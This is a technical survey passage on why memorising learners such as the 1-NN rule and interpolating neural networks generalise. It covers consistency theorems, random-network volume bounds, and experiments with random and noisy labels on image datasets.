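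The random forest did nearly as well without this information. A random forest is a vote among many decision trees, each trained on a random resample of the data. A standard resample contains about 63% of the examples, so most trees reproduce the label of any given training input. At a new input, different trees rely on different examples, and the vote averages out much of the noise. Nikolaou proves a related result for copies of a learner trained on independent samples. A majority vote among them reduces the expressed information exponentially with the number of copies, but it can't correct a prediction that most copies get wrong.

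Low expressed information therefore does not guarantee a low error. In the example with β = 1/2, nearly every sample leads to the same wrong prediction on the small class, so the expressed information there is close to zero. Nikolaou calls overfitting benign if both the expressed information and the share of inputs with a wrong typical prediction go to zero, tempered if only the share goes to zero, and catastrophic if the share does not.

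Across 120 combinations of learner, sample size and noise level in the running example, the rank correlation between expressed information and excess error was 0.96. Much of this follows from the identity, which relates the two whenever the typical prediction is right. The experiments also show that the typical prediction was usually right. Among learners that interpolated noisy labels, wrong typical predictions accounted for only about 4% of the excess error on average.

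A further test used 15 real datasets with added label noise. Nikolaou trained two copies of each candidate learner on separate halves of the data and chose the learner whose copies disagreed least. Among six learners designed to interpolate, the chosen learner's error was on average 0.0055 above that of the best candidate, compared with 0.0136 when the choice was based on held-out labels. The method did worse when the candidates also included rigid models such as linear classifiers, which change little from sample to sample even when they are wrong. The gap was then 0.075, compared with 0.020 for five-fold cross-validation.

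The result about storage also limits how tight generalisation bounds can be when they depend on the information a model holds about its training data. In the running example, one such bound on the gap between training and test error is at least 45 percentage points for every interpolating learner. The actual gap is about 15 points for the constructed memoriser and 27 for the 1-NN rule, but the bound can't be used to distinguish the two.

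### Removing or relabelling stored examples

The 1-NN rule becomes consistent under noise if it stores a suitable subset of the sample. Kontorovich and Weiss choose a distance γ and remove as few examples as possible so that any two remaining examples with different labels are at least γ apart. Suppose the stored inputs are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, with true label 0, and 0.8 and 0.9, with true label 1. Noise has flipped the label of 0.2. With γ = 0.15, the example at 0.2 is too close to those at 0.1 and 0.3, which have a different label. The method removes the example at 0.2, because keeping it would require removing the other two. The 1-NN rule on the remaining five examples then outputs the true label at 0.2 instead of the flipped one.

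If γ is too small, flipped examples remain, and if it is too large, the method also removes correct examples near the boundary. The method therefore picks the γ that minimises the misclassified share of the sample plus a penalty that rises as γ falls and shrinks as n grows. Kontorovich and Weiss prove that the error converges almost surely to the Bayes error in bounded spaces of finite doubling dimension. In their proof, a 1-NN classifier with a gap of γ gives the sign of a function with limited steepness, so a larger γ restricts how quickly the predicted label can switch.

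They tested the method on points along a spiral in the plane, where the probability of label 1 rises and falls smoothly between 0 and 1. Over a whole number of cycles, the Bayes error is 18.2% and the 1-NN error tends to 25% as the data grows. In the simulations, plain 1-NN did not approach the Bayes error, while the modified rule was competitive with k-NN and a support vector machine.

Another approach keeps only some of the stored inputs and relabels them. For a chosen distance γ, it selects inputs that are at least γ apart, with every other stored input within γ of a selected one. Each selected input then takes the majority label among the examples that are closer to it than to any other selected input, so correct labels outvote flipped ones, as in k-NN. Kontorovich, Sabato and Weiss (2017) proved in *Nearest-Neighbor Sample Compression* that this rule is consistent in spaces of finite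 doubling dimension, which made it the first efficient compression scheme for nearest neighbours with such a proof. They also found an infinite-dimensional example where the rule is consistent and k-NN is not.

In *Universal Bayes consistency in metric spaces*, Hanneke, Kontorovich and colleagues (2019) refined this rule into OptiNet, the universally consistent rule mentioned earlier. As n grows with γ fixed, the number of selected inputs grows more slowly than n, so the average number of examples behind each vote increases. The rule chooses γ by minimising an upper bound on its error, which rises with both the training error and the number of inputs kept. For a million examples, a training error of 10% and 99% confidence, the bound is 11.7% with 10 inputs kept and 15.9% with 100. With 10,000 it exceeds 100%, which makes it uninformative. OptiNet therefore keeps more inputs only if they reduce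 the training error enough to lower the bound.

The part of the bound that grows with the number of inputs kept comes from counting the ways to choose them and their labels from the sample. The logarithm of this count is roughly the length of a message specifying the choice. OptiNet thus has a bias towards storing fewer inputs, a form of simplicity bias that the plain 1-NN rule lacks. But consistency under noise doesn't require this particular bias. The k-NN rule and the weighted-neighbour method of Belkin and colleagues keep every example and reach the Bayes error by averaging over more labels as the sample grows.

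## Theorems about networks that fit their training data

A neural network can also fit every training label exactly, and in one limiting case it becomes the 1-NN rule itself. A network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a fixed activation function to it. The most common activation function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0. A network's width is the number of neurons in each layer, and its depth is the number of layers. Gradient descent, the usual training method, starts from random weights and repeatedly changes them a little in the direction that reduces the error on the training data.

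### Networks that become a 1-NN rule

Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Uhler (2023), in *Wide and deep neural networks achieve consistency for classification*, work out which classifier gradient descent produces when a network's width and then its depth go to infinity. At infinite width, the trained network is equivalent to a method that compares a new input with every training example using a fixed similarity measure, called a kernel. The activation function and the depth determine the kernel.

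For a network with the activation function (x² − 1)/√2 and inputs of length 1, the similarity between a new input and a training example is z, the cosine of the angle between them. Each hidden layer squares this similarity, so with L hidden layers the kernel is proportional to z raised to the power 2ᴸ. If the nearest example has z = 0.9 and the next one has z = 0.8, the nearest has 1.3 times the weight of the other with one layer, 43 times with five layers, and about 10⁵² times with ten. In the limit of infinite depth, only the nearest example counts, so the network is a 1-NN rule.

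Other activation functions lead to other classifiers. Let φ be the activation function, scaled so that φ(Z)² averages 1 when Z is a standard normal number. Write a for the average of φ(Z), b for the average slope of φ at Z, and c for the average squared slope. The table gives the limiting classifier in each case, with an example in which 30% of inputs have true label 1:

| Activation function | Averages | Classifier | Limiting error without noise | Limiting error with 10% of labels flipped |
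|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | a ≠ 0 | Majority vote of all examples | 30% | 34% |
| (x² − 1)/√2 | a = 0, b = 0 | 1-NN rule | 0% | 18% |
| (x³ + (√6 − 3)x)/√12, for two-dimensional data | a = 0, b ≠ 0 | Vote weighted by 1/distance² | 0% | 10% |

The ReLU network behaves this way because the similarity between any two different inputs approaches the same constant as depth grows, so every training example has equal weight when the network classifies a new input. The network still returns the stored label at each training input, so it is a lookup table that gives the more common label to every other input.

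When a = 0 and b is not zero, each example votes with a weight of about 1/distance^β, where

β = 2 ln(1/b²) / ln c.

For the cubic function in the table, b² = 1/2 and c = 2, so β = 2. The classifier is consistent when β equals the dimension of the data, as with the weighted votes discussed earlier. Radhakrishnan and colleagues give a suitable activation function for every dimension. Their theorem assumes that the inputs have a density on the part of a sphere where all coordinates are non-negative. Tanh and the sine function, which are also in common use, have a β close to 1. That is too small for data with more than one dimension, so distant examples have too much influence.

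These networks lack feature learning, in which training changes how a network represents its inputs. At infinite width, with the weight scaling used in this theory, training changes each weight so little that the kernel keeps its initial value. The kernel also depends only on the angle between two inputs. If only one of 100 coordinates affects the label, the other 99 still affect every comparison, however large the training set is. A finite network can learn to ignore them, so that inputs that agree on the relevant coordinate have similar representations in its later layers. Some infinitely wide networks therefore provably generalise for the same reason as 1-NN, but they lack an ability that may explain much of the success of real networks.

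Radhakrishnan and colleagues left open whether interpolating networks of finite width and depth can be consistent. In *Universal Consistency of Wide and Deep ReLU Neural Networks*, Ko and Huo (2024) proved that a classification rule based on wide and deep ReLU networks trained with the logistic loss, a standard measure of training error, is universally consistent.

### A network chosen at random

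Another group of theorems covers finite networks but replaces gradient descent with a simpler procedure called guess-and-check. It redraws all the weights at random until the network fits every training label. This amounts to choosing uniformly among all weight settings that fit the data.

Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, bound the error of such a network for realisable data. Let v be the probability that a single random draw computes the true function. For any error tolerance ε, the chosen network has an error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of examples n is at least

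(ln(1/v) + 3 ln(2/δ)) / ε.

The bound requires v to be below 1/2 and δ below 1/5.

We can see why this holds by treating the draws as if they were made before seeing the training data. The procedure stops no later than when it draws the true function, which takes about 1/v draws on average. A network with an error of at least ε fits n independent examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is less than e^(−εn). The chance that any of the 1/v draws has an error that large and still fits the data is therefore at most about e^(−εn)/v, which is small once n is well above ln(1/v)/ε.

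### Small networks inside large ones

The bound is useful only if v isn't too small. Suppose each weight can take one of Q values, including 0, and the activation function outputs 0 when its input is 0. Suppose also that a small network computes the true function. A large network then computes the same function if some of its neurons copy the small network and the rest have no effect on the output.

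For example, let the inputs have 100 coordinates, let the small network have one hidden layer of 10 neurons, and let the large one have a hidden layer of 1,000. A surplus neuron has no effect if its outgoing weight is 0, whatever its 100 incoming weights are. A copy of the small network therefore fixes only these weights:

- the 10 × 100 incoming weights of the copied neurons
- the 1,000 outgoing weights of all the neurons

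The large network has 101,000 weights, of which 2,000 are constrained and the other 99,000 can take any value. With Q = 4, v is at least 1/4²⁰⁰⁰, and the bound gives about 56,000 examples for an error of 5% with 99% confidence. If all the weights were counted, it would give 2.8 million. A learner restricted to networks with 10 hidden neurons would need about 28,000.

The volume argument is that weight settings that compute the true function make up a large enough share, or volume, of all settings for most data-fitting settings to be accurate. Buzaglo and colleagues show that, among settings that fit the data, the share with an error above ε shrinks exponentially as n grows.

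In deeper networks, the copied neurons must also give zero weight to the surplus neurons in the layer before. With 10 copied neurons in layers of 1,000, this requires fixing about 10,000 of the million weights in each layer. The number falls to 2,100 if each neuron has a scaling factor that multiplies its weighted sum, because setting one factor to 0 can switch off a whole neuron. Many real networks include a similar factor.

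The argument produces a simplicity bias without assuming a search for simple functions. Buzaglo and colleagues illustrate this with programs written as strings of bits, in which the computer ignores everything after the marker "END". If all strings have the same length and are equally likely, a program that takes 10 bits, including the marker, has probability 1/2¹⁰, because the remaining bits can be anything. A 20-bit program has probability 1/2²⁰, so the shorter one is about a thousand times as likely. This advantage would disappear if we instead listed each program once and drew uniformly from the list.

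Berchenko (2024), in *Simplicity Bias in Overparameterized Machine Learning*, also points out that building a function from randomly chosen parts differs from choosing uniformly among all functions. Similarly, each face of a fair die is equally likely, but with two dice a total of 7 is six times as likely as a total of 2 because more combinations produce it. Berchenko argues that this kind of bias can explain generalisation in large networks regardless of the optimiser, and that the bias arises differently in wide networks than in deep ones.

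### Continuous weights

If weights can take any real value in an interval, the probability that a random network exactly copies a small one is zero. Buzaglo and colleagues handle this case only for networks with one hidden layer, and they assume that training inputs are some distance from the surfaces where the true network's neurons switch on or off.

Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, extend the argument to ReLU networks of any depth. They use these symbols, in which d is a depth and no longer the dimension of the inputs:

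- **w and d** are the width and depth of a small network.
- **W and D** are the width and depth of the large network that the procedure draws, with W > w and D ≥ d.
- **p and s** are the numbers of inputs and outputs.
- **M** is the largest size a weight can have, and is at least 1. The procedure draws weights uniformly between −M and M.
- **τ** is a tolerance. A network fits an example if each of its outputs is within τ of the correct value.

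The inputs are independent draws from one distribution, and each coordinate lies between −B and B. The labels have no noise. The main assumption is that some small network, with weights no larger than M, stays within τ/2 of the true function on all possible inputs. Define the error as the probability that the chosen network is off by more than τ on a new input. With probability at least 1 − δ, it is below

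(C w W D ln q + ln(1/δ)) / n,

where C grows in proportion to p and s, and, for τ up to 1,

ln q ≤ (d + 2) ln(16MwD(pB + 2)/τ).

The error is therefore at most of order wdWD/n, apart from logarithms and the factor C. Madhow and Wang derive similar rates for classification, where a network fits an example if its largest output is for the correct class.

The proof uses approximate copies instead of exact ones, so each copied weight may vary within a short interval around its value in the small network. Surplus neurons get biases (constants added to their weighted sums) close to −M and very small weights on their connections from the copied neurons. This makes their sums negative, so ReLU outputs 0. The weights on all connections from a surplus neuron are free because they multiply this 0. With w = 10 and W = 1,000, a typical layer has 11,000 restricted parameters and 990,000 free ones.

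Each restriction keeps at least about 1/q of the possible values, and there are about wWD restrictions, so the approximate copies make up at least about q^(−wWD) of the total volume. A setting with an error of at least t fits the data with probability at most e^(−tn). The copies take up more volume than the settings with such errors that fit the data once tn exceeds wWD ln q, which gives the rate. The rate includes the factor d because a small change in an early layer can grow at every later one, so the permitted intervals may have to shrink exponentially with depth. This factor can be much smaller for networks that don't amplify such changes.

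The guarantee still requires a lot of data. With w = 10, d = 3, W = 1,000 and D = 10, wdWD is 300,000. Even if the logarithms and constants came to 1, it would take three million examples to bring the bound down to 10%. The bound also gets worse as W grows.

### Noisy labels

When noise flips labels, a random interpolating network can have the same limiting error as the 1-NN rule. Harel, Hoza and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets*, prove this for networks with weights of 0 or 1 and bit-string inputs. If noise flips each label independently with probability ε, the expected error approaches 2ε(1 − ε), which is 18% at ε = 10%, as for 1-NN. If the flips may depend on the input, the upper bound on the error at the same ε is about 28%.

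The two rules reach 18% in different ways. The 1-NN rule copies single noisy labels, so it disagrees with the true labels on 10% of inputs. For random networks, the figure comes from counting. Let q now be the share of inputs on which a network disagrees with the true function. It fits the sample only if it disagrees at exactly the flipped examples. If 10% of the n labels are flipped, this has probability q^(0.1n) × (1 − q)^(0.9n), or

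- 2^(−0.469n) for q = 10%
- 2^(−0.522n) for q = 20%
- 2^(−0.591n) for q = 2%.

Harel and colleagues construct a network that fits the sample by combining the true network with a second one that stores the flips. Storing the flips takes about 0.469n weights, so guess-and-check stops after roughly 2^(0.469n) draws. That many draws is enough to find a fitting network with q near 10%, but far too few for q = 2% or 20%.

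The same limit holds for the network with the fewest weights among those that fit the data. So even choosing the smallest network doesn't bring the error below that of 1-NN if the network must fit every flipped label. The theorems require networks at least 16 layers deep. For random networks, the width must also exceed n^(3/4), and the sample must be small enough that inputs rarely repeat.

Madhow and Wang allow real-valued weights and corruptions chosen by an adversary. After seeing the inputs, the adversary changes up to m of the n labels by bounded amounts. The chosen network must fit the changed labels, but its error is still measured against the true function. The theorem adds these assumptions:

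- The probability that the first input coordinate falls in an interval is at most a constant times the interval's length.
- M is at least some polynomial in n and the other quantities.
- W is at least of order w + s + m/D, which leaves room to store the changed labels.

The error is then at most of order W(wD + m)d/n, ignoring logarithmic factors. The proof adds narrow spikes to the small network's output, one at each corrupted input, so that the combined network fits all the labels. Each layer handles about m/D spikes. With 100 corrupted labels, ten layers and one output, the spikes need an extra width of 44. The proof uses the spikes only to show that enough fitting networks exist, and the chosen network need not contain any.

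The bound goes to zero if m/n does so fast enough. If the adversary corrupts a fixed share ε of labels and the depth grows with n, the bound levels off at around Wε, ignoring other factors. This holds over a wide range of sample sizes, but the logarithms eventually make the bound useless. At W = 100 and ε = 1%, Wε is already 100%. The 1-NN rule has a stronger guarantee when labels are flipped independently, because its disagreement with the true labels approaches ε, which is 1% here.

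### Distance and network size

The 1-NN error falls at a rate that depends on how the classes are arranged in input space. The bound for random networks depends instead on the size of the smallest network that computes the true function, regardless of how the classes are arranged.

Parity shows the difference most clearly. The 1-NN rule has to store nearly every string of bits, so each extra bit doubles the data it needs. But a ReLU network with one hidden layer can compute the parity of p bits with only p neurons. The first neuron outputs the number of ones, and the others make the network's output alternate between 0 at even numbers and 1 at odd ones. So the amount of data in Madhow and Wang's bound grows only as a power of p if the large network's size does too.

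The contrast is similar when a flat boundary separates the classes. In ten dimensions, halving the 1-NN error takes about a thousand times as many examples. No ReLU network can exactly match a sudden jump from 0 to 1, but one with two hidden neurons can replace the jump with a steep ramp. Madhow and Wang's theorem for such cases allows the small network to be wrong on a small share of inputs. For flat boundaries, it bounds the error at order WD/n, ignoring logarithmic factors, so halving the bound takes only about twice as many examples.

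The comparison can also favour 1-NN. Suppose the inputs form 1,000 small clusters, far apart, and a coin flip decides each cluster's label. By the earlier bound for separated classes, 1-NN reaches an expected error of 1% with about 37,000 examples. Most of these labellings have no description much shorter than 1,000 bits, so v is at most about 1/2¹⁰⁰⁰, and the bound for random networks requires at least 69,000 examples. On the fat Cantor set, no finite ReLU network computes the labels, because on a line such a network can separate only finitely many intervals. Guarantees that assume a fixed small network computes the labels therefore don't apply, but the 1-NN error still goes to zero.

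The network guarantee relies on a simplicity bias as defined at the start, where a function is simpler if it fixes fewer parameters. This bias comes from the architecture. Guess-and-check treats all weight settings that fit the data alike, and functions that small networks can compute are more likely only because more settings produce them. The 1-NN guarantee doesn't rely on any simplicity bias.

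### Random and trained networks

Nobody can run guess-and-check at a realistic scale. In the example with 1,000 hidden neurons, the guarantee allows for about 10¹²⁰⁴ draws. The theorems therefore apply to trained networks only if gradient descent tends to find the same kinds of functions as random sampling. Researchers disagree about whether such counting arguments apply to training.

Buzaglo and colleagues point out that, among networks that fit the training data, those with high error on new data make up an exponentially small share, so a training method that generalises badly must have a substantial chance of landing in that share. This makes bad generalisation look unlikely but doesn't rule it out, because gradient descent doesn't sample uniformly and could favour a rare set of weights, good or bad.

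Gradient descent provably favours a good solution in some cases. Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, study a simplified network that multiplies several matrices together. The task is to recover an unknown matrix of low rank, whose rows are all combinations of a few patterns, from fewer measurements than it has entries. As the width grows, guess-and-check gets worse, until it does no better on the unmeasured part than a random draw that ignores the data. Intuitively, the entries of a very wide random product are nearly independent, so fitting some of them reveals little about the others. Earlier work had proved that gradient descent does well on this task. Alexander and colleagues also prove that guess-and-check improves with depth, approaching perfect recovery, when the network has no non-linear activation function and the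 weights have a suitably normalised Gaussian distribution.

The width result is compatible with the volume argument, whose bounds also get worse as W grows with n fixed. But it shows that the architecture alone can't always explain why a wide trained network generalises.

In small experiments, trained networks also beat random ones, though the gap narrowed with more data. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) estimated the typical accuracy of random networks that fit their training data, using two-valued weights and images of handwritten digits. With 30 training images, a typical random network classified 28.5% of new images correctly, compared with 58.7% for one trained by gradient descent. With 600 images, the figures were 75.0% and 88.5%.

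Evidence also suggests that the initial bias affects trained networks. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) varied the spread of the random initial weights. A larger spread weakens the bias toward simple functions, and networks with the weaker bias generalised significantly worse when the true function was simple.

For real tasks, nobody knows how small a network could compute the true labels. Buzaglo and colleagues calculated how small it would have to be for their bound to match the test error of ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, which is about 30% on the ImageNet dataset. It would have an eighth as many channels (the counterpart of neurons in image networks) in each layer as ResNet-18, and about 241,000 parameters. They could not check whether such a network exists, because training one that small may fail to find the right weights even if they exist.

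## Experiments comparing neural networks with memorising rules

Experiments can test trained networks directly, but only at particular sample sizes. Most experiments that compare networks with memorising rules use small images, such as those in MNIST (28 × 28 pixel handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing in the same format) and CIFAR-10 (colour photographs in ten classes, including cats and ships). Experimenters often corrupt some of the training labels, because a network can fit a random label only by memorising it.

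### Random labels

The current debate goes back to *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), by Zhang, Bengio and colleagues. They trained several networks on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, once with the true labels and once with random ones. Without any measures to reduce overfitting, the accuracies were:

| Network | True labels: new images | Random labels: training images | Random labels: new images |
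|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 85.8% | 100% | 9.8% |
| Small AlexNet | 76.1% | 99.8% | 9.9% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 52.4% | 100% | 10.5% |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 50.5% | 99.3% | 10.6% |

On ImageNet, which has over a million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger network fitted 95.2% of random labels. We therefore can't explain why networks generalise by saying that they are unable to fit arbitrary labels.

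The 1-NN rule would also fit all 50,000 random labels and get about 10% of new images right. The experiment shows that networks can memorise a whole dataset, but not whether they do so when the labels are real. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017), which calls k-NN a classic example of a memorisation algorithm, found that when only some labels are wrong, a network's accuracy on new images first rises and then falls as it fits the wrong labels. The network learns patterns that many examples share before it memorises the exceptions, whereas the 1-NN rule stores every example in the same way.

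### Networks of lookup tables

Chatterjee (2018), in *Learning and Memorization*, found that a network of small lookup tables can generalise, even though a single table doesn't. The task was to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9 in black-and-white MNIST images. The network had five layers of 1,024 tables and a final table that gave the answer. Each table took k inputs, chosen at random from the layer before. For each of the 2ᵏ possible patterns of those inputs, it stored the more common label among the training images that produced the pattern. Training consisted only of counting, without gradient descent or a measure of distance between images.

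| Inputs per table (k) | Real labels: training | Real labels: new images | Random labels: training | Random labels: new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 89% | 87% | 60% | 51% |
| 12 | 99% | 90% | 82% | 51% |
| 14 | 100% | 83% | 92% | 51% |
| 16 | 100% | 66% | 98% | 52% |

A small table generalises because many training images share each pattern, so each entry averages over many images. A table with 16 inputs has 65,536 possible patterns for 60,000 training images, so many of its entries depend on few images or none. At k = 12, the network of tables could fit most random labels, yet it classified 90% of new images correctly when trained on real labels.

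Even with this method, random labels were harder to fit than real ones. It fitted 81% of the real labels using tables with 4 inputs, but needed tables with 12 inputs to fit 82% of the random ones. So the fact that neural networks also fit real labels more easily doesn't prove that they learn real data without memorising it.

On the same task, the 1-NN rule classified 97% of new images correctly, compared with 98% for a convolutional network, the standard type for images. This suggests that for MNIST, the distance between pixel values is a good guide to the label. The comparison used a single sample size, so it can't show whether the gap would close with more data. No experiment of this kind can establish that an error goes to zero, because it can only make a finite number of measurements.

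### Copying label noise

Label noise provides a more specific test, because the 1-NN rule copies wrong labels at a predictable rate. Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, labelled every CIFAR-10 image as either "animal" or "object". They then changed the labels of 30% of the cats to "object", which made about 3% of all training labels wrong, and trained a network until it fitted every label. On new images, the network classified roughly 30% of cats as objects but made few such errors on other animals.

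A 1-NN rule would behave this way if its distance measure placed cats closest to other cats, because 30% of the stored cats are labelled "object". A rule that averaged over many cats would classify nearly all of them as animals. Nakkiran and Bansal proved that 1-NN reproduces a group's label frequencies if the nearest neighbour of a new input usually belongs to the same group. They conjectured that interpolating networks also reproduce these frequencies for groups they can learn to tell apart.

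This fits the theorem that random interpolating networks can have the same limiting error as 1-NN under noise. But matching frequencies doesn't imply that a network copies the label of any particular training image. A network that labelled 30% of cats "object", regardless of which training cats were closest, would pass the same test.

### Nearest neighbours in learned features

Cohen, Giryes and Sapiro (2018), in *DNN or k-NN*, compared a network's individual predictions with those of a k-NN rule. They applied the rule, with k = 30, to the network's learned features, which were the outputs of its last hidden layer. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a version of CIFAR with 100 classes), the rule was about as accurate on new images as the network. For the deepest network, the two gave the same label to nearly every image.

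Some of this agreement follows from the classifiers' accuracy, since two classifiers that are each right on 95% of images must agree on at least 90%. Linear classifiers applied to the same features also agreed closely with the network. Training tends to gather the images of each class into a cluster in the last layer, and many different rules give the same labels when the clusters are well separated. Cohen and colleagues propose that networks generalise by learning a distance and then predicting by nearest neighbours. Their results are compatible with this explanation, but also with others.

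The match did not hold for networks trained on random labels. As a network finished fitting the labels, its predictions came close to those of the k-NN rule on the training images but moved away from them on new images. Networks trained on real labels showed a weaker version of this effect when they were made to overfit with less data and no regularisation.

Networks that memorise the same labels also do not learn the same function. Gu and Tresp (2019), in *Neural Network Memorization Dissection*, generated images that one network assigned strongly to a class and then tested other networks on them. Networks trained on real CIFAR-10 labels responded very similarly, even when they had different architectures, but networks trained on the same random labels responded differently even when only their initial weights differed. By contrast, the stored examples fully determine the 1-NN rule for a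 given distance measure, apart from ties.

Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, tested this by training 20 convolutional networks on each of three versions of CIFAR-10. The first version had the true labels, the second had random labels, and the third had random pixels in place of the images. The 20 networks for each version had the same training data and differed only in their initial weights.

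With true labels, the networks largely agreed on new images. With random labels, they came to agree almost perfectly on the training images, but their predictions on new images became more confident and disagreed more. Across different initial weights, every label was about equally likely for a given new image. With random pixels, the networks disagreed on new inputs about as much as 20 networks whose labels were independent.

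This shows that these networks don't all copy the label of the closest training image under the same distance, because they would then agree on new images too. Each network could still copy labels using its own distance, determined partly by its initial weights. The experiment compares only predictions, so it can't show whether they do this.

Attri and Guth also measured how many times a network had to see each example before it fitted 95% of the training labels. A lookup table needs to see each example once. For networks with random labels and a fixed batch size, the number was about

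34.7 + 75,000/n,

where n is the number of training examples. This gives about 59 presentations at n = 3,125 but only 36 at n = 50,000. A similar formula fitted the random pixels, although those inputs have no visual patterns in common. So the networks don't store each example independently, as a table would. The formula summarises single training runs at five sample sizes, and the cause of the effect is unknown.

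### Correct labels inside memorising networks

A network that has fitted many wrong labels can still contain information about the right ones. In *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025) gave each training label a chosen probability of being replaced with a random one. At 80%, with ten classes, 28% of the examples in each class still have the correct label, because a random label is sometimes the right one. Each of the nine wrong labels appears on 8% of them.

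If the nearest neighbour always had the same true class as the new image, a 1-NN rule would copy a correct label 28% of the time. The trained networks' accuracy on new images was close to this, at 34% on MNIST and about 25% on Fashion-MNIST.

Ketha and Ramaswamy then built a probe, a simple classifier that works on the outputs of one hidden layer. For each class, it finds the directions in which the outputs for training images with that label vary most. It assigns a new image to the class whose directions come closest to the image's output. The probe used the same corrupted labels as the network, but its accuracy was over 80% on MNIST and about 75% on Fashion-MNIST. In seven of the eight combinations of network and dataset, a probe on the best layer beat the network at every corruption level from 20% to 80%. The exception was ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, where the network was slightly better at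 20% corruption.

The probe can succeed because the correct label is still 3.5 times as common as any particular wrong one. Any method that pools enough similar images can therefore recover it, as k-NN does with a large k. Ketha and Ramaswamy tried five other probes, including k-NN, and found that accuracies were broadly similar and no probe was consistently best. Stopping training early also works. On MNIST with 80% corruption, the network's own accuracy peaked at over 90% during training.

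*On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization*, a March 2026 follow-up also by Ketha and Ramaswamy, tracked the probe's accuracy during training. In most cases it rose with the network's accuracy, peaked early and then fell less than the network's did. But at 80% corruption on MNIST, the best probe on an untrained network with random weights beat the best probe on the trained network. The high accuracy in that case is therefore not evidence that training gave the network hidden knowledge of the digits. At low corruption levels, probes did better on trained networks than on untrained ones on every dataset, so training did improve the features there.

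The follow-up also shows that the last layer often causes the poor predictions. Ketha and Ramaswamy computed one typical direction per class from the last hidden layer and used these directions as the network's final weights. In many cases this raised accuracy on new images without further training. For the networks they checked, accuracy on the corrupted training labels generally fell to about the share of labels that were correct. The edited networks had stopped reproducing the wrong labels, much as the k-NN rule does when k rises. The edit didn't help ResNet-18, and at low corruption levels it made that network worse.

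### Rules and facts together

In some tasks, a learner should memorise exceptions as well as learn a rule. English has a rule for past tenses, for example, but "went" is an exception. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) studies a mathematical version of this problem. Each input is a list of d independent Gaussian numbers. Most labels follow a rule, the sign of a weighted sum of those numbers, and the rest are coin flips, which represent facts. The learner should apply the rule to new inputs and recall the label of every fact.

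Kernel regression, which predicts from a weighted sum of similarities to the training examples, can both learn the rule and memorise the facts well, while a linear classifier can't. Suppose 10% of labels are facts and there are about 2.2 training examples per input dimension. In the limit of many dimensions, kernel regression with a suitable kernel and a squared-error loss recalls every fact and gets the rule wrong on 20.8% of new inputs. The lowest possible error for any method is 20.1%.

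Two properties of the kernel determine the result. One is how strongly the similarity between different inputs depends on the angle between them, which lets the method learn the rule. The other is an input's extra similarity to itself, which lets the method correct one stored label with little effect on other predictions. Too much extra self-similarity weakens the learning of the rule. With too little, the method cannot both store all the facts and reach its lowest error on new inputs.

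1-NN also recalls every fact, but here it learns almost nothing about the rule. With 2.2d examples in d dimensions, even the nearest example is almost perpendicular to a new input, so its label predicts the new input's label little better than guessing. The 1-NN error is about 47% at d = 1,000 and approaches 50% as d grows. This is consistent with the convergence theorem, which applies when the distribution, and therefore the dimension, stays fixed as n grows.

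Farné and colleagues then tested networks on CIFAR-10 images. Cat and dog images had their true labels, while 1,228 car images, a fifth of the training set, had random ones. After training each network, they froze its features and refitted only the final layer, with varying penalties on large weights. When the features came from random weights, the penalty that gave the lowest error on new cats and dogs made the classifier fail to reproduce many of the car labels. With features from a trained four-layer network, the classifier with the lowest error still reproduced all 1,228.

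So the network didn't have to give up the facts to learn the rule. But the facts were all about cars, and the rule was about cats and dogs. Exceptions among the cats might interfere more, as the mislabelled cats did in Nakkiran and Bansal's experiment. Farné and colleagues also caution that their test doesn't establish that depth made the difference.

### Rare examples

Vitaly Feldman's *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) gives a theoretical argument that memorising unusual examples may also improve accuracy on new inputs. Many classes contain rare types, such as an unusual breed of dog, that appear only once in the training data. A learner that ignores such an example because it looks like noise will misclassify later inputs of the same type.

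Feldman and Zhang (2020) tested the argument in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*. They defined an example as memorised if the network usually classifies it correctly when it is in the training set and usually misclassifies it otherwise. This definition is narrower than storing a label. In the threshold problem with 100 examples, the 1-NN rule stores every label, but if each example were removed in turn, the rule would misclassify only about 0.5 of the 100 on average.

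Feldman and Zhang trained thousands of networks on random 70% subsets of the data, because training a separate set of networks without each image would have taken too much computation. For each image, they then compared the networks that had seen it with those that hadn't. In CIFAR-100 they found about a thousand memorised training images that each strongly affected the prediction for at least one test image, often a very similar one. Removing these images lowered test accuracy by about 2.5 percentage points, roughly as much as removing 11,000 random images.

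The 1-NN rule benefits from rare examples in the same way, because a single stored example is enough to label similar ones correctly. Voting can remove this benefit, as in the example of the two distant balls. The experiment suggests only that a learner that can't tell rare examples from wrong ones may do better by fitting both, not that memorising wrong labels helps. In 2025 Mo Zhou, Haoyang Ma and Rong Ge extended the argument to new combinations of rare features, which a network might handle after memorising each feature separately.

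### A preference for simple functions

Testing whether networks prefer simple functions requires a measure of simplicity and a way to compare functions that fit the same data. Chris Mingard and colleagues ran such a test in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), using functions that map seven bits to one. There are 128 possible inputs, so each function corresponds to a string of 128 output bits, and there are 2¹²⁸ functions. They measured a function's complexity by how poorly its string can be compressed.

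After training on 64 of the inputs, the networks did much better than random guessing on the other 64 when the true function was simple, but little better when it was complex. Networks with random weights also computed simple functions far more often than complex ones, so this bias towards simple functions existed before training.

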